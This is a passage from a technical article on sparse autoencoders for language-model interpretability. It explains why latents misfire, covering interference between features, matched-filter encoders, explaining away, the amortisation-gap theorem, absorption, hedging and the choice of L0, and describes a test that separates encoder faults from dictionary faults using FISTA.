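| 3.5 | 83% | 0.01% | 99% | 81% |
| 4.0 | 68% | 0.001% | nearly 100% | 97% |

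A higher threshold helps a lot but lowers recall. The best possible F1 is about 0.93 for the more common feature, at a threshold near 3.1, and about 0.83 for the rarer one, at a threshold of about 3.7. Rare features therefore need higher thresholds than common ones.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, so training can make a latent harder to trigger without changing how strongly it fires. In a BatchTopK autoencoder, all latents share one cut-off, so training can make a particular latent harder to trigger only by changing its weights or bias, which also changes how strongly it fires. If TopK kept the 34 largest of 16,384 pre-activations in this example, the cut-off would fall near 3.3, and each sample would have about four false alarms and four misses.

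### Tilting the encoder away from the decoder

A better encoder row can reduce interference without giving up recall. With two directions 60 degrees apart, latent 2 can use the encoder row

$$g_2 = \frac{d_2 - 0.5\,d_1}{0.75}.$$

The encoder row of latent 2 has a dot product of 1 with $d_2$ and 0 with $d_1$, so the latent measures its own feature exactly and doesn't respond to feature 1. The row is 30 degrees away from the latent's decoder direction. If the two pointed the same way, the latent would misfire.

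Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate the same point with features for "cat" and "happy". An encoder row has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of other features, but not necessarily close to its own feature's direction. They construct examples in which every encoder row is almost perpendicular to its own decoder direction and the readout still works. These examples require long vectors. If encoder rows and decoder directions all have lengths near 1, each row must align with its own decoder direction for the readout to be accurate.

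In a sparse autoencoder, the decoder direction is the feature's "true" direction in the sense that it is what the feature adds to the activation. The encoder row is a way to measure the feature. A low cosine similarity between the two is therefore not evidence of a fault, and a high one doesn't show that the latent fires correctly.

With more features than dimensions, an encoder row can't be perpendicular to every other feature. It can still give priority to those that interfere most. Let $C_j$ be the covariance matrix of everything in the activation except feature $j$. If we require $g \cdot d_j = 1$, so that the latent responds to its own feature at full strength, the variance of the interference is $g^\top C_j\, g$. The row that minimises it is

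$$g_j = \frac{C_j^{-1} d_j}{d_j^\top C_j^{-1} d_j},$$

and the variance that remains is $1/(d_j^\top C_j^{-1} d_j)$. Engineers call this row a matched filter and have long used it to pick out a known signal from noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. If the interference is Gaussian and independent of feature $j$, no other linear row separates active samples from inactive ones better.

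If features are independent, each one contributes to $C_j$ in proportion to the variance of its coefficient. A feature active on 40 percent of samples with a strength of 5 has a variance of about 6, while a feature of the same strength active on 0.05 percent of samples has a variance of about 0.01. The matched filter therefore mostly suppresses interference from common features.

Suppose feature $j$ has an overlap of 0.15 with one very common feature, and the remaining interference has a variance of about 0.9 in every direction. If the encoder row is $d_j$, the common feature adds 0.75 to the pre-activation on 40 percent of samples. The matched filter reduces this to about 0.1 by tilting the row only about 7.5 degrees, so the row's cosine similarity with the decoder direction is still 0.99.

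This probably explains part of the supervised probes' success on SynthSAEBench data, because logistic regression can learn such tilts. Probes can also use real dependencies between features. For instance, evidence that a parent feature is inactive is also evidence that its child is inactive.

### What no linear readout can remove

Tilting can move interference from common features to rare ones, but there is a limit to how far it can reduce the total. The earlier bound on overlaps between feature directions extends to any encoder rows, as long as every latent responds to its own feature at full strength. The table of dot products between the $N$ encoder rows and the $N$ feature directions then still has ones on its diagonal and a rank of at most $D$, and the sum of its squared entries is still at least $N^2/D$. Averaged over the entries off the diagonal, this gives

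$$\text{mean squared overlap} \;\geq\; \frac{N-D}{D(N-1)}.$$

Borobia and colleagues stress that the full-strength condition is essential. Without it, shrinking the encoder could make the overlaps as small as desired, but would also shrink the latent's response to its own feature.

For three features in a plane, the average squared overlap is at least 0.25, which means a typical overlap of 0.5. Directions 120 degrees apart already reach this minimum, so tilting them cannot reduce it.

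For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the bound is 0.00124, compared with a mean squared overlap of 1/768, or 0.00130, for random directions with no tilting. The best possible encoder is therefore only 5 percent better when all features count equally. In the earlier example, the standard deviation of the interference would fall from 0.94 to 0.92, and the false-alarm rate from 0.83 to 0.71 percent. Nearly all the benefit of tilting must come from differences in how often, how strongly and in what combinations features are active.

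Borobia and colleagues also calculated the mean squared overlap left by the best linear readout for 40 published decoder matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the internal layers of a language model. All 40 were above the bound, by 0.6 to 20 percent, while random directions came within 0.05 percent of it. The researchers then compared sparse autoencoders trained with the same recipe on a language model and on a copy of it with random weights. The autoencoders trained on the random copy were only 0.4 to 0.7 percent above the bound. This suggests that the excess on the trained model comes from what it has learned, although they compared only one such pair of models.

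These percentages are weak evidence of firing accuracy, because the calculation uses no activations and gives common and rare features equal weight. A dictionary containing several copies of the same set of perpendicular directions can reach the bound exactly, even though no encoder could determine which copy of a direction was active.

An encoder row that works well on average can also fail on unusual combinations. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together. If their directions overlap positively, a text about Christmas raises the pre-activation for "December", which usually helps. On a text about Christmas in July, the same overlap could cause a false alarm.

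### Explaining away

Tilting subtracts a fixed proportion of the evidence for other features. Ideally, a latent would subtract only the interference from features that are active on the current sample. This requires information about which features the other latents have detected.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* illustrates explaining away with a standard example. Wet grass could mean that it has rained or that a sprinkler was on. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely. Rain also accounts for the wet grass, so the sprinkler becomes less likely, even without any new evidence about the sprinkler itself. Similarly, when two directions are 60 degrees apart, an activation equal to $d_1$ gives some support to latent 2, but feature 1 explains all of that support.

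Per-sample inference can reproduce this by correcting the code repeatedly. Vompa's version starts with the code $f$ from a TopK encoder and computes the residual $r = x - W_{\text{dec}} f$, the part of the input that the code doesn't yet explain. It then updates the code to

$$f \leftarrow \text{TopK}\big(f + \eta\, W_{\text{dec}}^\top r\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a learned step size, and sets any negative values to zero. Here are the first few updates for the earlier example with directions 120 degrees apart, if $\eta = 1$ and at most two latents may fire:

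| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| After one correction | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| After two | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0 |
| After three | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0 |
| True coefficients | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

Latent 2 was silent because feature 1 pushed its pre-activation down. After the procedure subtracts most of feature 1, the remainder points clearly towards feature 2. The same decoder gives the right support after one correction, and the strengths approach their true values.

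Matching pursuit subtracts features too, but picks them one at a time. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out that theory guarantees one-pass recovery only when the dictionary's directions overlap little, while matching pursuit can tolerate strong overlaps within small groups of directions. On images of handwritten digits, their matching pursuit autoencoder learned a dictionary with more overlap than the one-pass designs, but the directions it chose for any one image overlapped less, because subtracting one direction leaves little for similar directions to explain.

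A single-pass encoder can't exactly reproduce explaining away. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proves this for data in which each feature is independently on or off and the activation includes Gaussian noise. If a feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other feature's, no function of a single weighted sum of the inputs gives the exact probability that the feature is active.

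A latent with the correct decoder direction can still fire incorrectly because the right correction for another feature's contribution changes from sample to sample. The latent should subtract the whole contribution when the other feature is clearly active and nothing when it is clearly inactive. In between, the correction depends on how strong the evidence for the other feature is, which the latent's single weighted sum doesn't represent separately.

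The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU, and BatchTopK with its fixed threshold, but not TopK, which compares the latents' pre-activations with one another. A TopK encoder still doesn't subtract one feature's contribution from another's, so in the 60-degree example, latent 2 can fire when only feature 1 is active and $k$ is 2.

The proof doesn't give the size of the error, and a slightly wrong probability may not change whether a latent fires. The paper's experiments suggest that explaining away matters more as overlap increases. Its method lets latents with positively overlapping directions suppress one another. Removing all interaction between latents made the learned directions worse on SynthSAEBench data, especially in fewer dimensions. When the latents could only excite one another, almost all of them fired. The full method had a higher firing F1 than the one-pass autoencoders it was compared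 with, but it also used a different learning rule, so better inference may explain only part of the improvement.

Explaining away can also fail, even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose a third feature's direction lies exactly midway between the two directions that are 60 degrees apart. If both outer features are active with a coefficient of 1, their sum points along the middle direction. Matching pursuit picks the middle latent with an activation of 1.73 and stops, because the residual is zero. This produces two misses and a false alarm. Any method that looks for the sparsest code would do the same, because one active latent is sparser than two.

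More iterations don't always help on real activations either. Vompa trained autoencoders on the language model Qwen3-4B and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when their reconstructions replaced its activations. The loss rose by 0.100 with a one-pass TopK encoder, 0.098 with four corrections and 0.132 with sixteen. Matching pursuit did much better, at 0.041. Vompa suggests that it suits language models because a few of their features are far stronger than the rest, so subtracting those first makes the others easier to detect. However, these results measure reconstruction, and matching pursuit reconstructed SynthSAEBench data best while firing poorly.

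### The amortisation-gap theorem

O'Neill and colleagues prove a more general limit on one-pass encoders. The amortisation gap is the loss in code quality from using a fixed encoder instead of the best per-sample inference. Their theorem gives conditions under which this gap can't be zero:

- There are $N$ features in $D$ dimensions, with $D < N$.
- At most $K$ features are active at once, where $K$ is at least 2, and every combination of up to $K$ features can occur.
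- The directions are suitable for compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements, so per-sample inference can find the correct code.
- The encoder is one matrix multiplication followed by ReLU.

For the proof, suppose that the encoder recovers every code exactly. Consider $N$ samples, each with a different feature active alone, and for simplicity let all the coefficients be 1. The pre-activations form an $N \times N$ table, with a row for each sample and a column for each latent.

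On sample 1, latent 1 must output 1 and every other latent must output 0. The diagonal of the table therefore contains only ones, and the other entries can be zero or negative because ReLU maps both to 0.

Features 1 and 2 can also be active together in one sample, because $K$ is at least 2. The encoder's matrix multiplication is linear, so the pre-activation of latent 1 on this sample is the sum of its pre-activations on samples 1 and 2. That sum must still be 1. Since the pre-activation on sample 1 is already 1, the pre-activation on sample 2 must be exactly 0, not negative. The same argument applies to every pair of features, so all off-diagonal entries are zero.

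The table is therefore the identity matrix, which has rank $N$. But the encoder computed every entry from an activation with only $D$ dimensions, so the rank can't exceed $D$. Since $D$ is smaller than $N$, this is a contradiction, and the encoder must get some codes wrong.

The example of three directions in a plane shows where the argument applies. If the encoder rows are the true directions, the table has ones on the diagonal and -0.5 everywhere else, and its rank is 2. ReLU sets the negative entries to zero when only one feature is active, but they cause errors when two features are active together.

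The proof leaves out biases, but adding them doesn't help if coefficients can vary, because a latent can output the exact coefficient at two different strengths of its feature only if its bias is zero. The argument also works for JumpReLU and TopK, because a latent that fires in these designs outputs its pre-activation unchanged. The theorem does not apply to an encoder with a hidden layer, because its pre-activations are not a linear function of the input.

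This theorem requires recovering the exact strength of every active feature in every possible code, so an encoder could fail this test and still fire perfectly. In an example based on Garg and colleagues' construction, there are a million on-off features, at most three are active at once, and every pair of directions has an overlap below 1/6. Total interference is then always below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 makes every latent fire correctly on every sample. By their formula, random directions in about 2,000 dimensions are enough. Firing precision and recall are both 1, even though the activations are slightly wrong and the theorem still applies.

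O'Neill and colleagues say their claim is about the worst case. They cite earlier work showing that one pass can recover the support with high probability when codes are random and the encoder starts close enough to the true dictionary. Their experiments also found a gap on random codes, but the theorem doesn't predict its size, so it can't explain why a particular autoencoder has an F1 of 0.8 instead of 0.95.

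### How many dimensions correct firing needs

Results on the number of dimensions show more clearly how much the worst case differs from typical data. Let $k$ be the maximum number of features active at once and $m$ the total number of features. Compressed sensing can recover every sparse code exactly using a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$, if the directions are well chosen and the recovery method can be nonlinear.

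Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough for a linear readout to get every coefficient right to within a fixed error, on every possible sample with up to $k$ of $m$ features active. They also prove that almost as many dimensions are necessary. The number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but far fewer can be active together than with nonlinear recovery.

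The $k^2$ comes from the worst possible combination of features. If every overlap is at most $\mu$, then $k$ active features with coefficients up to 1 can produce interference as large as $k\mu$, so $\mu$ must be smaller than the permitted error divided by $k$. The largest overlap between random directions shrinks only as $\sqrt{\log m / D}$, so making it $k$ times smaller takes $k^2$ times as many dimensions.

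Choosing better encoder rows doesn't avoid this interference. Garg and colleagues show that with too few dimensions, some encoder row must overlap noticeably with at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these overlaps have the same sign, so a sample with those $k$ features active has too much interference. The same bound holds if features are only on or off and the latent only has to fire correctly. Adding a bias and ReLU makes no difference, because they don't change which samples have the higher weighted sum.

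On a typical sample, the overlaps have different signs and mostly cancel, so interference grows as $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. Vompa shows that a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log m$ is then enough for all the latents to be correct with high probability. The table applies these results to 34 active features out of 16,384. For the one-pass encoders, all coefficients are at most 1 and interference must stay below 0.5.

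| Method | What it guarantees | Sufficient dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Per-sample inference | Exact codes on every sample | A small multiple of 210 |
| One pass, true directions as encoder rows | All latents within 0.5 on a given sample, with 95 percent probability | About 3,600 |
| One pass, true directions as encoder rows | All latents within 0.5 on every possible sample | About 180,000 |

The last figure is useless in practice, since 16,384 dimensions would be enough to make all the features perpendicular to one another. For this many active features, a guarantee over all possible samples effectively rules out superposition.

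The figure of 3,600 is more relevant, but it is also conservative and requires every latent to stay within the permitted error. An encoder with 768 dimensions falls well short of that standard, but it can still have high average precision and recall if its thresholds are suitable and the interference is moderate. Per-sample inference might recover the whole support with 768 dimensions, at least when given the true directions and no noise.

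Avoiding false alarms is the harder part of meeting this standard, because there are 16,350 inactive latents and only 34 active ones. Each inactive latent gets interference from all $k$ active features and each active latent from the other $k-1$, so interference is nearly the same for both. A level that rarely causes any misses can therefore still cause many false alarms.

Errors on one sample are not independent, because all latents read the same activation. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, in which a layer of thresholds computes logical combinations of features, such as "A and B". They find that bringing the expected number of errors close to zero can take more dimensions than making every output correct with high probability, because in rare cases many outputs are wrong at once. If firing errors cluster in the same way, a few bad samples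 could account for most of an autoencoder's false alarms.

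## Misfires that training rewards

If the planted features' directions were all perpendicular, the features wouldn't interfere with each other, but some firing errors would remain. An autoencoder that makes these errors has a lower training loss than one whose latents match the features, so gradient descent can move away from the correct solution even when it starts there.

### Absorption

Suppose a parent feature, "starts with S", is active on 10 percent of samples. Its child, the word "short", is active on 2 percent, always together with the parent. Their directions $d_p$ and $d_c$ are perpendicular, and each feature's coefficient is 1 whenever it is active.

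A correct autoencoder fires both the parent's and the child's latents on the child's samples. But if the child's latent has a decoder direction containing both features, it can reconstruct these samples alone, and the parent's latent can stay off. The reconstruction is just as good with one latent fewer. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this error absorption in *A is for Absorption*, because the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction.

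| Latent | Fires on | Precision | Recall | Cosine of decoder direction with its feature | Cosine of encoder row with decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's | 8% of samples | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Child's | 2% of samples | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The parent's latent has exactly the right direction but fails to fire a fifth of the time its feature is active. The child's latent fires whenever its feature is active and never otherwise, but its direction is wrong. The direction score averages 0.85 over the two latents and F1 averages 0.94, but these averages don't show that the two errors are in different latents.

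Absorption can also cause a latent to be paired with the wrong feature. If the parent has a coefficient of 5 and the child 4, the mixed direction of the child's latent has a cosine of 0.78 with the parent and 0.62 with the child. Pairing by nearest direction then matches the child's latent with the parent, and the latent's F1 drops from 1 to 0.33. One-to-one pairing avoids this because the parent's own latent fits the parent exactly.

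The encoder learns the exception by subtracting the child's direction from the parent's row. *A is for Absorption* describes a family of solutions in which $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| | Encoder row | Decoder direction | Activation, parent alone | Activation, both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | $d_p - \delta d_c$ | $d_p$ | 1 | $1 - \delta$ |
| Child's latent | $d_c$ | $d_c + \delta d_p$ | 0 | 1 |

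When both features are active, the reconstruction is $(1-\delta)d_p + d_c + \delta d_p = d_p + d_c$, which is exact for every $\delta$. The activations add up to $2 - \delta$ on these samples and to 1 on samples with the parent alone. An L1 penalty is therefore proportional to

$$0.08 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (2 - \delta) = 0.12 - 0.02\,\delta.$$

Every small step towards absorption lowers the loss, so the correct solution is not a local minimum. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as it absorbs more. If directions must have unit length, the child's latent has to fire more strongly, and the loss falls from 0.12 to about 0.108 instead of 0.10, but it still falls at every step.

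Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tested this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with four latents. One feature was active on 25 percent of samples and the other three on 5 percent each. When all four were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features appear only alongside the common one, still on 5 percent of samples. The common feature's latent stopped firing when both were active, which puts its recall at 0.8, as in the example above. The latents for the other two features stayed correct. Since only the co-occurrence changed, this is strong evidence that the hierarchy caused the error.

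### Partial absorption

Full absorption reconstructs perfectly only if the two features keep the same relative strength. The formal model in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) makes this a condition: wherever both features are active, their activations are proportional. If the strengths vary separately, one latent can't represent both. The toy experiment shows what happens when the parent's strength varies a little:

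| Parent's coefficient | Child's coefficient | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers fit a $\delta$ of about 0.78. The child's latent always supplies 0.78 of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent adds whatever is missing. When the parent's coefficient is below 0.78, the parent's latent would need a negative activation, so it outputs zero.

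Firing recall can miss this error almost completely. If the parent's strength has a standard deviation of 0.1, it falls below 0.78 on only about 1.4 percent of the child's samples. With a cut-off at zero, the parent's latent then has a recall above 0.99, even though it fires at about a fifth of the correct strength on the child's samples. A regression slope computed on those samples alone would reveal the error.

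The parent's latent can misfire even when the child feature sometimes appears without the parent feature. When 5 percent of the child's appearances were without the parent, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on samples with both features.

The pattern doesn't require an L1 penalty either. The researchers also found it in a BatchTopK autoencoder with $k = 2$, trained on 12 features. But the probabilities they give imply an average of 2.14 active features per sample, so this autoencoder could not have fired a latent for every active feature. The experiment shows that BatchTopK autoencoders can absorb, but not that they do so when $k$ is large enough to allow a latent for each active feature.

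### Absorption in a language model

*A is for Absorption* also examined Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The second latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the initial S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction.

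Switching off the "short" latent made the model much less confident that the word starts with S. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from it, switching the latent off had no significant effect. This supports absorption over the simpler explanation that the main latent is a poor detector, because the missing first-letter information was in the "short" latent and the model used it.

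Absorption was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. The researchers think their rates are underestimates, because they count a case only when the main latents do not fire at all and a single other latent has a dominant effect.

Ordinary feature splitting, in which several latents divide a feature's samples, also lowers recall. In the model from *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, those latents all share one decoder direction. With absorption, however, the latent that covers the missed samples has a mixed direction and is easy to mistake for a detector of something else.

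### Hedging

Absorption requires a separate latent for each of the two features. If the autoencoder has too few latents for that, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing part of the feature that has no latent into a latent for a related feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*.

Take the same parent and child, but only one latent. For simplicity, let the latent use one unit vector $g$ as both encoder row and decoder direction, with no biases. Its reconstruction of $x$ captures $(g \cdot x)^2$ of the squared length, so the best $g$ is the leading eigenvector of the table of average products of the coefficients:

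$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.10 & 0.02 \\ 0.02 & 0.02 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This eigenvector is proportional to $d_p + 0.24\,d_c$. A latent in this direction has an average squared error of about 0.015, compared with 0.020 for a latent that represents only the parent. Its cosine with the parent is 0.97. Its precision and recall are still 1, because the child never appears without the parent. Hedging has therefore made the latent's direction less accurate without affecting the accuracy of its firing, while absorption had the opposite effect on the parent's latent.

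The measured result is close to this calculation. The researchers trained a one-latent autoencoder on a parent active on 25 percent of samples, with the child active on a fifth of those. The child's component was about a quarter of the parent's in both the encoder and the decoder. Increasing the L1 penalty didn't help, because the child's component never made the latent fire more often. The mixing gets worse as the child becomes more common. If the child is active on three quarters of the parent's samples, the same calculation gives a cosine of 0.76.

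Hedging lowers precision when the second feature can appear without the first. In another experiment, feature 1 was active on 25 percent of samples. Feature 2 was active on 20 percent of those and on 10 percent of the rest, so it appeared alone on 7.5 percent of all samples. If the mixed latent fires weakly on all of these, its precision for feature 1 is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.075), or 0.77. A larger L1 penalty does help here, because the extra firings add to the penalty. Hedging occurred with a coefficient of 0.001 and disappeared at 0.1.

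For features that tend to exclude each other, the latent learned a negative component of the missing feature, so it fires too weakly when both are active and may miss faint examples. For independent features, the latent was correct.

Hedging probably explains why the SynthSAEBench decoder trained on true activations scored only about 0.87 on direction, since many features without latents were related to features that had them.

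To measure hedging in language models, *Feature Hedging* adds 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continues training. If the old latents contained parts of the features that the new latents learn, their decoder directions should lose those parts. The researchers subtract the change expected for random directions and compare the result with a copy trained for equally long without the extra latents. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present with 65,536.

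Making an autoencoder wider therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka training has the same trade-off. Its inner levels have to reconstruct the input without the later latents, so their reconstruction error rises if a parent's latent doesn't fire on the child's samples. But each inner level is also a narrow autoencoder, so it hedges.

Hedging adds the child's direction to the parent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts it. In a toy model with one parent and three children, giving the inner level a quarter of the usual weight made the two errors nearly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each level inward improved several benchmark scores. Chanin's later audit found one of those benchmarks, targeted probe perturbation, unreliable, so the toy result is more convincing.

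### When too few latents may fire

An autoencoder with enough latents can still mix features if it isn't allowed to fire enough of them. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 40 percent of samples, so the true L0 was 2. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned every feature exactly.

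They then started a second autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the four other features all gained a positive component of the first feature. This component was negative when the correlation was -0.4 and absent when there was no correlation. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

A larger experiment used 50 planted features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The autoencoder was again correct at the true L0. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong, and the latents for common features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

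Reconstruction error explains the result at low L0. With five latents firing per sample, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the correct directions. Researchers usually compare designs by reconstruction at a fixed L0, which would lead them to reject the correct autoencoder here.

*Sparse but Wrong* proves a small case with two features, in which only one latent can fire per sample. In its example, feature 1 is active alone on 40 percent of samples and together with feature 2 on another 40 percent. The average error is 0.4 if latent 1 represents feature 1 exactly, but 0.2 if it points midway between the two features.

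The proof fixes latent 2 at feature 2, which never appears alone in this example. If latent 2 instead moves midway between the features while latent 1 stays at feature 1, the error drops to zero. That solution is absorption, and it gives latent 1 a recall of 0.5. So where one feature implies another, a low L0 can cause absorption as well as mixing.

The toy experiments compare directions, but L0 alone limits the firing scores. Recall divided by precision is the number of latent firings per feature appearance. With one latent per feature and scores pooled over all firings, this ratio equals the autoencoder's L0 divided by the true L0.

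If the true L0 is 11, an autoencoder with an L0 of 5 can't exceed a recall of 0.45, even if every firing is correct. At an L0 of 18, precision can't exceed 0.61. Between these values, raising L0 lowers the pre-activation threshold for firing, which lets in both weak appearances of the feature and weak false alarms. Recall therefore tends to rise and precision to fall, as happened on SynthSAEBench and with Gemma Scope autoencoders on first letters.

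The best L0 for a language model is less clear. In *A is for Absorption*, first-letter latents had the highest F1 at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. *Sparse but Wrong* found that sparse probing worked best at an L0 of around 200, and concluded that most autoencoders in use have too low an L0. The papers used different autoencoders and tasks, but some of the disagreement may come from their different scores. Sparse probing tracks direction scores more closely than it tracks firing F1, and on synthetic data direction scores also favoured a higher L0. An L0 of 200 may be better for learning directions but too high for using single latents as detectors.

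The best L0 also depends on width. With only 25 latents for the 50 planted features, the directions were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average, but some hedging remained even at that L0.

Correcting L0 late in training may not remove incorrect latents. An autoencoder that moved gradually from an L0 of 20 to 11 still learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 kept many incorrect latents. JumpReLU autoencoders were less sensitive, because a wide range of sparsity penalties led to an L0 close to 11.

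### Noise suppression or absorption?

Researchers have disagreed about why a latent's encoder row often differs from its decoder direction. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) considered the difference useful in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a one-layer language model. They found that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder rows that were further apart, which would stop one feature from activating another's latent. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work, found a median cosine of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder row and decoder direction and gave a similar explanation.

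The absorption experiments suggested a less favourable explanation, since absorption also produces a low cosine. If absorption is the main cause, tying the encoder and decoder, which forces them to use the same vectors, should help. A tied latent with direction $d_p$ has a pre-activation of 1 whether or not a perpendicular child is active, so it can't learn the exception. Tying did solve absorption in the simple toy model, but *Broken Latents* reports that problematic patterns remained in tied JumpReLU autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B. Tying also rules out the matched filter, which is a real benefit when features overlap.

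Both explanations can be right, even for different latents in the same autoencoder. The cosine between encoder and decoder can't distinguish them, but the encoder's response to the other feature can. Scale the encoder row so that its dot product with its own feature is 1, then take its dot product with the other feature's direction:

| | Noise suppression, features 60 degrees apart | Full absorption, perpendicular features |
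|---|---|---|
| Cosine between encoder row and decoder direction | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Encoder's response to the other feature | 0 | -1 |
| Recall when the other feature is inactive | 1 | 1 |
| Recall when the other feature is active | 1 | 0 |

Noise suppression removes the other feature's effect on the latent. Absorption makes that effect negative, so the child feature cancels the parent's effect. This would be strange in a good detector, because the parent is always active when the child is.

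With planted features, the most direct test is to add the child to samples where only the parent is active and encode them again. A latent that suppresses noise should hardly change, while one affected by absorption should weaken or stop firing. Interference from a child that overlaps negatively with the parent could also weaken it, so one should check whether the child latent's decoder direction includes the parent's. Partial absorption may barely change recall, so the comparison should use activation strengths.

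### Does the one-pass encoder cause absorption?

*The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026) attributes absorption, feature splitting, dead latents and latents that fire too often to amortised inference, meaning the use of one shared encoder for all inputs. Sun, Wang and Hu tracked these faults during training and found that greater sparsity usually made several of them worse. The faults became much less severe when they replaced amortised inference partly or wholly with per-sample inference. They also propose a compromise that needs less computation, which groups latents by how widely the directions of their inputs vary.

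This explanation is plausible for dead latents, because a latent can have a useful decoder direction but an encoder row whose output never reaches the threshold. Such a latent has a high direction score and zero recall. Per-sample inference selects latents using the decoder, so it can bring the latent back into use.

The explanation works less well for absorption, because the toy model produces absorption without any amortisation gap. With unit-length decoder directions, the activations on a sample with both parent and child add up to 2 under the correct dictionary and 1.41 under the absorbed one. An L1 penalty would therefore favour the absorbed dictionary even if the dictionary were learned with per-sample inference. Once the decoder has absorbed the parent, per-sample inference fires only the child's latent on such samples, as the encoder does.

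The improvement that Sun and colleagues report could still be real. In a language model, a one-pass encoder may fail to activate a parent's latent even where the decoder has absorbed only part of the parent's direction, and per-sample inference would activate it. But some of the improvement could come from the measure. If it requires the parent's latent to be completely inactive, as the original absorption rate does, a case with even a very weak activation would no longer count as absorption. With planted features, one could settle this by measuring the parent latent's strength on the child's samples before and after changing the inference method, with the decoder held fixed.

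## Finding out whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault

Latents can misfire because training gave the encoder poor rows or thresholds, or because the dictionary (the full set of decoder directions) has the wrong directions and no encoder could use them well. To find out which, we can keep the decoder fixed and replace the encoder with a better method of finding codes. If the firing scores rise, the encoder was at fault. If they stay low, the problem is probably in the dictionary.

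O'Neill and colleagues built their experiments around this separation. They credit the swap to a 2024 progress update by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind. A commenter on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* recalls suggesting the same swap in work from that year.

### The test step by step

1. Encode new samples with the trained encoder, and record the direction score, firing precision and recall, code correlation and L0. Pair latents with features by decoder direction and keep these pairs for the rest of the test.
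2. Freeze the decoder, discard the encoder, and find the code for each sample by per-sample inference.
3. Keep the latents that fire in the new code and refit their strengths without a sparsity penalty.
4. Calculate the same scores for the new codes. The decoder and the pairs haven't changed, so any difference comes from the codes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the planted directions in place of the decoder. This shows how well the inference method can do on these data with a perfect dictionary.

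Per-sample inference has a penalty that controls how many latents fire. The penalty should be set on a separate batch so that L0 is close to the original encoder's. Otherwise the scores could change just because more or fewer latents fire.

If the autoencoder has fewer latents than there are planted features, step 5 needs two runs, one with all the planted directions and one with only those paired with a latent. The difference between their results shows how much the narrow dictionary hurts performance.

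The test takes little compute. Choi and colleagues timed per-sample inference with 12,288 latents at about 8 microseconds per sample on a data-centre GPU, so 500,000 samples would take a few seconds.

### How FISTA finds a code

The usual method for step 2 is FISTA, the "fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm". For one input $x$, it looks for the code that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|x - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{dec}} f\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j, \qquad f_j \geq 0.$$

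The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty weighted by $\lambda$. Decoder vectors should have unit length, or the penalty will favour latents with longer vectors.

FISTA starts with every activation at zero and repeats two steps:

$$y = f + m\,(f - f_{\text{previous}}), \qquad f_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; y + \eta\, W_{\text{dec}}^\top (x - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{dec}}\, y) - \eta\lambda\big).$$

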